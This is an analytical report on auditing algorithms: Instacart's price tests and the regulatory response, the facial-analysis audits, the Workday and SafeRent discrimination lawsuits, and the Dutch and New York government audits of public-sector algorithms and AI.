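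On 17 December Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation and sent Instacart a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information, about its Eversight software (Vimal (2025), in *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart’s AI-led pricing tool*). The FTC would not confirm this but said it was "disturbed" by what it had read. The next day Instacart agreed to refund $60 million to customers in a separate FTC case about delivery fees and subscriptions.

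Instacart was still defending the tests on Thursday 18 December, the date Customer Experience Dive gives for the company's "wildly misleading" statement. On Monday 22 December, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately, and that two families shopping at the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores, and food brands and retailers can still offer discounts to selected customers. Instacart had said that behavioural data might play a part in those discounts.

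### Publicity and the threat of enforcement

CBS News' *Instacart to end AI price tests for retailers following investigation* reported that Instacart attributed its decision to customer feedback. Groundwork Collaborative credits public backlash. Both have a reason to prefer this explanation, since a company would rather be seen listening to its customers than giving in to a regulator, and a campaign group wants to show that its campaigns work.

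The dates fit either explanation. Instacart defended the tests through more than a week of bad publicity, then dropped them five days after the news of the FTC's investigation, which suggests the investigation mattered. But the publicity was also growing during those days, and ending the tests would not protect Instacart from penalties for what it had already done.

Publicity has the better claim to the earlier change at Target. When Instacart said that those tests had ended, the researchers had published nothing, and no regulator had publicly shown an interest. A company can sensibly change course when it learns that a damaging story is coming. (Instacart might also have finished the tests on schedule.)

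Reuters reported that the FTC was responding to the investigation, so publicity and enforcement were also connected. Without the three groups, there would probably have been no federal demand in December. Publicity seems to have started the process, and the threat of enforcement probably sped it up.

It helped that shoppers could easily understand the finding. In a survey by the researchers, 72% of recent Instacart users did not want the company to charge people different prices for any reason (James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). Instacart's customers could also buy their groceries elsewhere, whereas a rejected job applicant has no such leverage over an employer that uses hiring software. Readers would also need far more explanation to be angry about an impact ratio.

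### The law catches up, with a different practice

On 8 January 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, wrote to Instacart asking for details of its pricing and its agreements with 14 retailers and brands, including Costco and Coca-Cola. Her letter relied on the state's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which had taken effect two months earlier. The act requires a company that uses an algorithm and personal data to set a price to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" (Digital Policy Alert's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act*). James complained that Instacart had put its disclosures on a page that customers could reach only through the fine print.

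Other authorities then widened the inquiry to more companies. The chairman of the House Oversight Committee wrote to Instacart and Uber in March (House Oversight Committee, 2026). In August the FTC proposed a policy explaining when it may be illegal to use personal data to set prices without disclosing it.

On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices: Instacart, DoorDash, Uber, Lyft, Delta, United, JetBlue, Walmart and Target. Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, reports that they must describe the data, tools and procedures behind their prices, and that those employing gig workers must do the same for pay. The companies have 45 days to answer, so the first replies are due around mid-December. The FTC can go to court if a company refuses. The orders are part of a market study and don't accuse anyone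 of breaking the law.

In an earlier study, begun in 2024, the FTC questioned eight consultancies and other intermediaries that supplied pricing tools. The agency's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, closed the study, and the FTC now says it learned nothing from it about actual pricing decisions. The new orders go to the companies that charge the customers, so the responses could answer the question that the volunteers' screenshots left open. The FTC has given no date for publishing its findings.

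The New York City Council voted 44 to 5 on 12 November to ban "surveillance pricing". The bill covers algorithmic prices that differ between customers based at least partly on personal data. It was awaiting the mayor's signature in early December, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani celebrated the vote, according to Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026). A similar state bill, which legislators passed in June, was still awaiting the governor's decision.

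The Instacart investigation was one of several influences on the city's bill. The Council also cited a report that Target's app charged $499 for a television when the shopper was inside the store and $599 in the car park (Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). It also mentioned a whistleblower's claim that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low.

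If Instacart assigned prices at random, as it said, the city's ban would not have stopped its tests, because random prices don't use personal data. The study showed that shoppers saw different prices, and legislators responded by banning prices based on personal data, which the study had not found. The ban may still be a good idea, but it will be harder to enforce. DCWP, the agency that struggled with the hiring law, could fine a company up to $1,000 per violation, but it would have to show what data the pricing algorithm used, and screenshots of prices would not be enough. The agency's new data division could help with this.

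### Earlier audits of facial analysis

An auditor has to repeat a test to find out whether a company has fixed a problem, because the company's announcement alone can't show that. The best-known example is a repeated test of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how accurately products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified people's gender from photographs. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each face by gender and skin type, and counted the software's mistakes. All three products misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. The overall error rates, between 6% and 12%, hid most of this difference.

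Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs. They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit had not named:

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
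| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The named companies had all released new versions with far fewer errors, while the other two did about as badly as the named companies had at first. This is probably the best evidence that a public audit can improve a whole group of products within months. The researchers had told the companies about the problem before publishing, so each had time to prepare a response.

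The comparison is weaker evidence that publicity caused the difference, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos the first time. Amazon's 31% error rate could have fallen from 50%, which would mean Amazon improved about as much as Microsoft without being named, or it could have risen from 20%. To isolate the effect of publicity, the researchers would have needed to test all five companies at the start, name some of them at random, and test all five again. Even then, with only five companies, one unusual result could have changed the conclusion.

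Reusing the photographs made the two audits comparable, but it also let companies prepare for a known test. A company could have collected more pictures of darker-skinned women, which would help real users, or adjusted its software to suit formal portraits of politicians, which might not. Testing new photographs alongside the old ones would have helped show which kind of change a company had made.

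Even after the software became more accurate, it was still an open question whether anyone should use it. Amazon disputed the second audit's methods. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon paused police sales of its facial recognition software, Microsoft said it would not sell to the police without a federal law, and IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software. The audits had given campaigners evidence, but the protests were a much stronger reason for the companies to act.

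### Legal risks for outside auditors

The Instacart volunteers used ordinary customer accounts and looked at prices that any customer could see, which kept their legal risk fairly low. Auditors take bigger legal risks when they create fake accounts or use software to collect data at scale, but they often need these methods to find out why a system behaves as it does.

The most common obstacle is a company's terms of service, the contract users accept when they open an account. These terms often ban false identities and automated data collection. A company can close the accounts of users who break them, as Facebook did to the New York University researchers in 2021. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy under an order from the FTC. Sam Levine, then an FTC official and now DCWP's commissioner, replied that the order did not prevent research in the public interest.

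American auditors used to worry that breaking these terms might also be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, but that risk is now smaller. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious job seekers to test employment websites for discrimination, and a federal judge ruled that breaking the websites' terms would not violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are allowed to use a system don't commit a crime under the Act just by using it for a forbidden purpose. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges merely because someone had created fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites. A later administration can withdraw that policy, and it doesn't stop companies from bringing civil claims under the Act.

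Companies can also sue for breach of contract. LinkedIn failed to persuade an appeals court that the data firm hiQ had probably broken the anti-hacking law by collecting public profiles, but a trial judge later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over its reports about hate speech on the platform. In 2024 a judge dismissed the case under a Californian law against lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public issues, and X appealed. Not every state has such a law, and a small organisation may run out of money or give up before it wins.

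Stanford HAI describes a proposal by Deborah Raji, one of the facial-analysis auditors, to give outside auditors formal protection in the United States. A national board would certify them, and a regulator such as the FTC would arrange their access to companies' data. Congress has not created such a system.

European researchers have more rights when they study the largest platforms. Article 40 of the DSA requires these platforms to let eligible researchers collect publicly accessible data for studies of systemic risk. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data. The Commission fined X in December 2025, partly for obstructing this research, including through terms of service that banned eligible researchers from collecting public data. But these rights cover only research on systemic risks from very large platforms and search engines in the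 EU, so they would not apply to a study of grocery prices in Seattle.

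## Private lawsuits over hiring and tenant-screening software

People who sue a company can get a court order for its records, which outside auditors can only ask for. If they win, the court can award damages or make the company change its software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants have spent almost four years trying to show that widely used hiring software discriminates. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, tenants with housing vouchers reached a settlement that bars a screening company from scoring voucher holders unless an outside party has validated the score.

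### The claim against Workday

Workday's software collects and processes job applications for thousands of employers. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023. He is a Black man over 40 who, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, says he has anxiety and depression. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday, and he says he was rejected every time. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) mentions an application he sent at 12:55 a.m. that was rejected within an hour. The timing suggests nobody read it, though a simple rule set by the employer, such as a required licence, could have produced the same result.

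A hundred rejections don't by themselves show that hiring software discriminates. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, cites figures from the plaintiffs that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Someone with a 2% chance at each job would have about a 13% chance of being rejected for all 100, even if the software were fair. The plaintiffs therefore need data on many applicants to show discrimination.

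The case now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight also measures how well an applicant fits a job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought the company HiredScore in 2024.

Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools look only at qualifications, are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability, and leave hiring decisions to its customers. This answers a claim of deliberate discrimination better than it answers the remaining claim, because software can disadvantage a group without any record of who belongs to it. For example, Mobley's CV lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, and a graduation year gives a good idea of someone's age.

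### When a vendor is liable

Federal employment law covers employers, employment agencies and their agents, and a software vendor isn't obviously any of these. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Judge Rita Lin asked both sides before a May 2024 hearing whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold software that rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employer might not know about the intentional discrimination, so it might go unpunished if the law didn't cover the vendor.

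Judge Lin ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss in July 2024 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She rejected the claim that Workday had meant to discriminate but ruled that it could be liable as its customers' agent, because employers had allegedly handed it a traditional part of hiring, deciding who gets past the first stage. A vendor whose software only applies the employer's own criteria would not be an agent, she wrote, and she compared such software to a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age.

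At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the plaintiffs still have to prove that Workday acted as an agent. But the ruling matters for auditing because, unlike New York City's hiring law, it puts legal pressure on the company that designs the software.

California law may reach further. In June 2026 Judge Lin let claims under the state's employment law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, warn vendors that the law could apply even when the applicants and jobs are in other states.

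### The age-discrimination collective

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom Workday's AI had not recommended. Each person must choose to join this collective action, whereas a class action for damages usually includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out.

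Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the notice could reach hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin replied that the large scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to deny notice. Workday also argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, although its website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". The order left open whether a grade such as "good" counts as a recommendation, though a "low" clearly doesn't.

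To get preliminary certification, Mobley only had to make substantial allegations that a single policy, the use of Workday's AI, had affected everyone in the group. Applicants didn't have to show that they would otherwise have been hired, because having to compete on unequal terms is enough for a court order to stop the practice. Damages would require more individual evidence.

### Proving disparate impact

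In a disparate-impact claim, plaintiffs allege that a practice harms a protected group disproportionately, whatever the company intended. The certification order lists three things the plaintiffs must prove for the age claim.

**A significant disparity.** Suppose Candidate Skills Match gives "strong" or "good" to 4,000 of 10,000 applicants under 40 and to 3,000 of 10,000 applicants 40 or older. The impact ratio is 0.75 (30% divided by 40%). The gap is about 15 standard deviations, and courts often look for two or three, so chance can't plausibly explain it. With 50 applicants in each group and the same percentages, the gap would be about one standard deviation, and a fair tool would produce one at least that large about 30% of the time.

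Pooling applicants for different jobs, which can hide discrimination in New York's audits, can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose a tool recommends 20% of applicants of every age for office jobs and 60% for warehouse jobs. If 800 of 1,000 older applicants apply for office jobs and the rest for warehouse jobs, and the reverse is true of 1,000 younger applicants, the tool recommends 28% of the older group and 52% of the younger. The ratio of the two rates is 0.54, although age makes no difference in either job. So the expert needs to know which job each person applied for.

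The plaintiffs have to identify the specific practice that caused the harm, whether a grade, ranking or filter, rather than just point to an employer's hiring as a whole. This is harder when each customer chooses which features to switch on.

A recruiter who never looks at the grades may reject older applicants for other reasons. A good test of causation would compare older and younger applicants' interview rates before and after an employer turned the feature on, using employers that never turned it on as a control.

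If the plaintiffs prove all three, the company can try to justify the practice. In race and sex cases, it must show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. The plaintiffs can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. Under the age law, the company only needs to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

An audit under New York's law covers only part of the first step. At trial, the court has to reach a conclusion on every step, and if the plaintiffs win, the judge can order a remedy.

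### Private claims after the federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop enforcing civil rights laws on the basis of disparate impact. Pinto Brown's *Federal Court Grants Class Certification in Workday AI Case* notes that private plaintiffs can still use the theory. Congress wrote it into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991, and a president can't repeal a statute by order. Judge Lin certified the age collective 23 days after the order.

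Private plaintiffs have still lost the EEOC as an ally. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a brief the agency filed supporting Mobley. The brief relied on guidance that the agency later deleted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Losing the agency's investigations probably hurts plaintiffs more. Workers generally have to file a charge with the EEOC before they can sue, and the agency can then demand an employer's records at no cost to the worker. If it closes the charge without investigating, workers can still go to court, but they have to find and pay for the evidence themselves.

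The age claim has its own legal weakness, because some appeals courts have held that the federal age law's rule on disparate impact protects employees but not job applicants. Judge Lin has let the applicants' claims go ahead, and Law360 reported in July 2026 that Workday had failed to get an early appeal. If a higher court disagrees with her, the federal age claim could fail however strong the statistics are.

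### What discovery can reach

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other. The parties can also subpoena outsiders, such as Workday's customers. On paper, this gives a plaintiffs' expert much better access than the Instacart volunteers had. In *Mobley*, the results have been disappointing so far:

| Evidence | Outside auditor | Plaintiffs' expert | In *Mobley* |
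|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicants' records | Only what people donate or publish | Whatever a court orders from those who control it | The court refused to make Workday produce its customers' records |
| Applicants' ages | Volunteers can state them | Only if the records include or suggest them | Workday says the data has none |
| The company's own bias tests | Only if published or leaked | Yes, unless they are legally privileged | Privileged |
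| Employees' accounts | Voluntary interviews | Testimony under oath | A Workday witness has testified |
| Freedom to publish | Usually wide | Often limited by a confidentiality order | Some filings are public |

In 2025 Judge Lin expected Workday to be able to get applicants' records, because its contracts let it disclose customers' data under a court order. A year later a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, decided that this clause didn't give Workday legal "control" of the records, since Workday couldn't obtain them on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, add that some customers who received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, so Workday and its customers could each refer the plaintiffs to the other. Judge Beeler did order Workday to produce federal filings on the make-up of its own workforce,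 because it uses the same tools in its hiring.

The plaintiffs' lawyers also wasted time. Workday had suggested by June 2025 that they subpoena employers, according to Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025), and it gave them a customer list that October. They had still issued no subpoenas by January 2026. Judge Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". They had apparently left whole volumes of Workday's documents unopened for months. The lawyers disputed this and said that the AARP Foundation, a charity for older people, might join them (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026)). Plaintiffs need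 enough staff to use their legal right of access.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the classes and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. If Workday is right, the age claim lacks expert evidence on two of its three elements.

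Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that the software caused any particular rejection. But people join such a lawsuit because employers have rejected them, so their accounts would look alike even if the software had made rejection more likely. Interview rates for all applicants at both sets of employers would be better evidence. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

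### Whether liability discourages audits

A company that tests its software and finds discrimination has created evidence against itself. If it keeps selling the software, the test also shows that it knew about the discrimination. Lawyers therefore advise clients to run such tests under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice.

Judge Beeler accepted this approach in her May 2026 ruling. The plaintiffs wanted the data, code and results of Workday's bias tests, and argued that engineers' code doesn't become legal advice just because a lawyer is involved. They also argued that Workday had given up any privilege by advertising its testing in an "AI Fact Sheet" and by showing some 2023 results for Spotlight to an external auditor. She sided with Workday because its lawyers had selected the data, the purpose of the testing was legal advice,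 and no regulator had received the results. Raw applicant data isn't privileged, but the lawyers' choices about what to compile and compare can be. Judge Lin upheld the ruling in June.

Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* calls the decision a roadmap. The firm, which defends employers, recommends that lawyers choose the data and methods for a company's private tests from the start and keep those tests apart from any done to satisfy a regulator. This would likely lead to two sets of audits, since a company could test privately, see which tools or data look bad, and then commission the public audit. Outsiders could not tell whether the company had fixed the problems it found, which would help applicants, or had only learned which data to leave out, which would hurt them.

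Other lawyers recommend regular testing. Fisher Phillips tells developers to build in bias detection and validation, and Bracewell (2025) quotes its lawyer Brian Patterson as saying that any tool that ranks or recommends applicants must be validated. A company that has never tested its software will struggle to show that the software measures anything relevant to the job. Under California rules in force since October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim. Patterson adds that the required tests are "nearly impossible" because most AI tools are black boxes. That goes too far, since an employer can compare selection rates without seeing inside the software, although it is harder to show why the score predicts good work.

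A company can't use a bias test in its defense and also keep the results privileged. Houston Harbaugh warns that a defendant who tells the court "we tested for bias and found none" puts the privilege at risk. Workday, which did test its software, kept the privilege partly because it had not used the results to argue that its tools were fair. So the threat of liability probably leads companies to test more but disclose less. Bad results are the most likely to stay hidden, as with New York's unpublished audits, so a judge may never see the most informative evidence in the case.

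### The SafeRent settlement

SafeRent sells landlords a score meant to predict whether an applicant will be a reliable tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a tenant's rent. She had a good reference from her landlord of many years. SafeRent gave her a low score, and the prospective landlord's agent turned her down.

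She and others sued in federal court in Massachusetts in May 2022. They argued that the score relied heavily on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored the voucher. In Massachusetts, voucher holders are disproportionately Black and Hispanic, and these groups also have lower credit scores on average, so the plaintiffs claimed a disparate impact by race under the Fair Housing Act. Their argument also counters SafeRent's likely justification, because even if credit history predicts missed rent among tenants in general, it may be a poor predictor for someone whose rent mostly comes from a public agency.

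SafeRent replied that landlords make the decisions, much as Workday says employers do, but in July 2023 the judge let the housing discrimination claims against it proceed. The company settled without admitting fault, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including the plaintiffs' legal fees. It also had to stop giving landlords scores or accept-or-decline recommendations for applicants with vouchers for five years. A third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new score for these applicants before SafeRent introduces it.

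The auditor here is in a stronger position than most in this field, because SafeRent can't choose a lenient reviewer alone and has no score to sell without a good result. In the government's case against Meta, by contrast, the software stayed in use while the reviewer checked it. But SafeRent can avoid the audit by never proposing a new score. Landlords can still see applicants' credit records and reject them on that basis, and removing the score doesn't reveal how often they do. The case ended without a trial, so no court decided whether the old score had been discriminatory.

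### What lawsuits miss

*Mobley* will be just over four years old at the March hearing, which will decide only who can sue together. Software changes faster than the case has moved. Workday did not own two of the three challenged features when Mobley filed his complaint, so anyone trying to measure their effects had to start well into the case.

The SafeRent settlement is public because a class settlement needs a judge's approval. An individual plaintiff can usually settle in private, often with a promise not to discuss the case. The company may fix the software or just pay the plaintiff, and other applicants don't learn there was a problem. Even in a public case, confidentiality orders can keep the experts' data from researchers who might have checked it.

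Most people who are harmed also don't sue, because they have no reason to suspect the software. Mobley became suspicious after more than 100 applications and some very quick rejections. Someone who applied for three jobs and got three "low" grades would see only three ordinary rejections. Tenants get somewhat more information, because federal credit-reporting law generally requires a landlord who rejects someone over a screening report to tell them so and name the company that supplied it. The applicants in *Mobley* had no such notice. When they asked to join the collective, an outside administrator had to check whether the employers they named had turned on Workday's AI.

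## State audit offices that examine governments' own algorithms

State audit offices traditionally check how departments spend public money, and some now examine the algorithms that help decide who receives a benefit or whom an inspector visits. They can see the records of the government bodies they audit without a lawsuit, whereas job applicants suing Workday have spent years trying to get records that other companies hold. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which is not a court of law, has examined such algorithms since 2021.

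### Why the Dutch audits began

In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to pick out suspicious claims and penalised families on suspicion alone. It wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded their benefits back. According to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022), this affected tens of thousands of families, many of them poor or from ethnic minorities. Amnesty International found that the algorithm took into account whether a parent was a Dutch citizen (DutchNews.nl, 2021). The Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was discriminatory.

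The scandal was one of several reasons for the audits. *Understanding algorithms* (January 2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit's first report on the subject, also cited a 2020 court ruling against SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, and a public argument about the government's Covid-19 app.

The Court originally selected the tax authority's risk model for its next audit, but the authority had stopped using it in July 2020, after more than seven years, so the audits came too late to help the families in the scandal.

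### What the auditors ask for

The government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court wrote an audit framework in consultation with many government bodies. It drew on existing laws and standards, and grouped its questions under four practical headings:

| Heading | What the auditors ask to see |
|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | A written purpose, regular risk assessments, a list of who is responsible for what, agreements with suppliers, and monitoring results |
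| Model and data | The reasons for design choices, proof that the data represents the people concerned, checks for bias, and comparisons of inputs with outputs |
| Privacy | A register of personal data, a privacy impact assessment where the law requires one, the legal basis for using the data, and the information given to the public |
| IT management | Logs of changes, lists of who has access, proof that people lose access when they leave, and backups |

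A fifth heading, ethics, runs through the others. For example, the questions about bias also serve the principle of fairness.

Comparing inputs with outputs shows whether the process has missed anyone. If 10,000 applications go into an algorithm and 9,990 decisions come out, ten applicants have no decision. The Court found that agencies often skipped this comparison and assumed all was well if they saw no error messages.

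The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) describes how its auditors assess an algorithm. They ask the agency to explain how it limits each risk, request documents as proof, and interview staff. They then rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective safeguard normally means a high remaining risk, but the auditors can rate the risk lower if something else limits the damage. For example, if an agency can't show who is able to change an algorithm's code, the risk is normally high, but it might be lower if a second employee has to approve every change. The agency can comment on the draft and send more evidence before the auditors finalize the ratings. An algorithm fails if the remaining risk is high on even one important point.

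### The audit of nine algorithms

In May 2022 the Court published its results for nine algorithms, of which three passed:

| Algorithm | Result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners | Passed | |
| Helps decide whether someone is medically fit to drive | Passed | |
| Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Passed | |
| Assesses applications for housing benefit | Failed | IT management |
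| Assesses applications for Covid-19 business support | Failed | IT management |
| Assesses applications for state pensions | Failed | IT management |
| Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed | Supplier agreement, bias, privacy, IT management |
| Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | Supplier agreement, IT management |
| Forecasts where and when crime will occur | Failed | Bias, privacy, IT management |

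The Court chose algorithms it thought were likely to have problems, so these results don't mean that two-thirds of all government algorithms would fail. The failures varied in seriousness. All six agencies had weak control over who could use or change the algorithm, and for three of them this was the main problem.

The police had not checked their forecasting system for bias. Such checks matter because the system learned from past crime records, which partly reflect where officers used to patrol. Suppose two districts have the same number of drug offences, but officers patrol one more heavily and record 200 offences there and 100 in the other. A model trained on those records would forecast twice as much crime in the more heavily patrolled district. If the police then sent even more patrols there, they would record more offences, and the new data would seem to confirm the forecast.

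Most of the other agencies hadn't checked for bias either, and some lacked the expertise to. The auditors examined safeguards and models but did not themselves measure outcomes for different groups, so the Court could not rule out bias. A pass therefore means an agency had reasonable safeguards, which is weaker evidence of fairness than an impact ratio based on real decisions. Many DSA audits have the same weakness.

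### How the government replied

The state secretary for digitalisation accepted the findings and promised to fix the problems. She asked the departments' information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could safely stay in use. They reassured her, and she concluded that the risks were sufficiently controlled for the time being. This was a form of self-review, because the officers worked for the departments responsible for the algorithms.

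Several agencies disputed the conclusions of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). In the report, the Court called the replies from the police and the migration department "particularly worrying" because they seemed to contradict the state secretary's promises.

In answers to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, the justice minister objected that the Court had used the wrong criterion. The auditors had marked the police down for not carrying out a privacy impact assessment under the EU's general data protection law, but the police come under a separate law. That law did not require such assessments when the police introduced the system, and the police had since concluded that the system did not meet the conditions that would require one. The minister had a point about the privacy rating, because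 auditors should apply the law that covers the body they are auditing, but this does not excuse the police's failure to check for bias.

### Counting the government's AI systems

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they had used or tried out. All 70 replied, and the Court's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) counted 433 systems. The organisations were using 120 of these and experimenting with 167, and they had abandoned most of the rest. Only 22 of the 433 appeared in the government's public register of algorithms.

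The organisations did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use were performing as expected. They had assessed the risks of 132 of the 287 systems in use or under trial, had not assessed the risks of 81, and did not know whether the risks of the other 74 had been assessed. Some of the missing assessments are understandable, because an organisation may not yet know what data an early experiment will need. But a third of the systems that organisations rated as high-risk also had no assessment.

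Organisations rated 30 of the 287 systems as high-risk under the EU AI Act and 155 as minimal-risk. The Court warned that organisations had an incentive to choose a low rating, because high-risk systems must meet much stricter rules. It did not check the ratings or anything else the organisations reported, and it makes no judgements or recommendations in this type of quick study.

The count also left out many important algorithms because it covered only systems that learn from data. A program that follows fixed legal rules to decide who gets housing benefit isn't AI under this definition, although a mistake in it could affect just as many people.

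The government said it wanted a more consistent approach to risk assessment. State secretary Zsolt Szabó said it was a "top priority" to find and scrap systems that the AI Act would soon ban, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear* (2024). No organisation reported using a banned system, but a few told the Court they weren't sure.

### Later audits of the police and customs

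The Court now examines algorithms as part of its yearly audit of government departments. It was examining three for the audit due in May 2025, as in previous years, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that rate, it would take 40 years to examine the 120 AI systems in use in 2024.

In May 2026 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) reported on algorithms at the customs service and the police. Its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) calls for improvements to the algorithm that customs officers use for export checks, and rates the export control policy as mediocre partly because the algorithm needs them.

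The police system, iTrechter, applies profiles to data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. According to the Court's answers to parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the police had given objective reasons for the characteristics in the profiles, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination. But they had done nothing about indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking characteristic mostly affects one group. They gave every profile a clear purpose, but for about half of those examined they had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data. The police plan to replace the software, which was partly out of date, so they could not always demonstrate that it was secure.

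The police had not carried out a privacy impact assessment for iTrechter either. The Court had found two of the same weaknesses, in privacy and bias, in different police systems four years apart. The 2022 audit may have led to improvements in the crime forecasting system, but evidently not in all the police's algorithms.

### New York's audits of government AI

The New York State Comptroller, whose office also audited the enforcement of New York City's hiring law, has examined how the city and state governments manage their own AI. A 2023 audit covered a sample of city agencies from January 2019 to November 2022, including the police, the schools, and the departments for buildings and children's services. It found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to managing AI. A 2025 audit found that the state government had no effective framework for its agencies' use of AI either.

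City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes the Comptroller's August 2026 follow-up on the city. By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the 2023 recommendations. It had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee, and begun assessing the risks of AI tools. But it had no complete inventory of its tools, no consistent standards across agencies, and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Some risk assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools.

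The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. This doesn't answer the criticism, because agencies can report more tools and still leave some out. An audit office could look for missing tools by comparing the inventory with agencies' software purchases. This would also be useful in the Netherlands, where one organisation told the Court that it might buy software without realising it contained AI.

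The New York audits examined how agencies manage AI in general. The Dutch auditors also examined individual algorithms, so they could tell a minister which safeguard was missing and who had to provide it.

### Powers and staff

Audit offices have several advantages over other auditors. The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch audit office, could inspect most of the models it chose and reported that algorithms were usually not black boxes to it. Audit offices are also permanent, so they can return years later to check whether an agency has kept its promises. Under the DSA, a platform can replace an auditor whose conclusions it dislikes, but a government agency can't replace its audit office.

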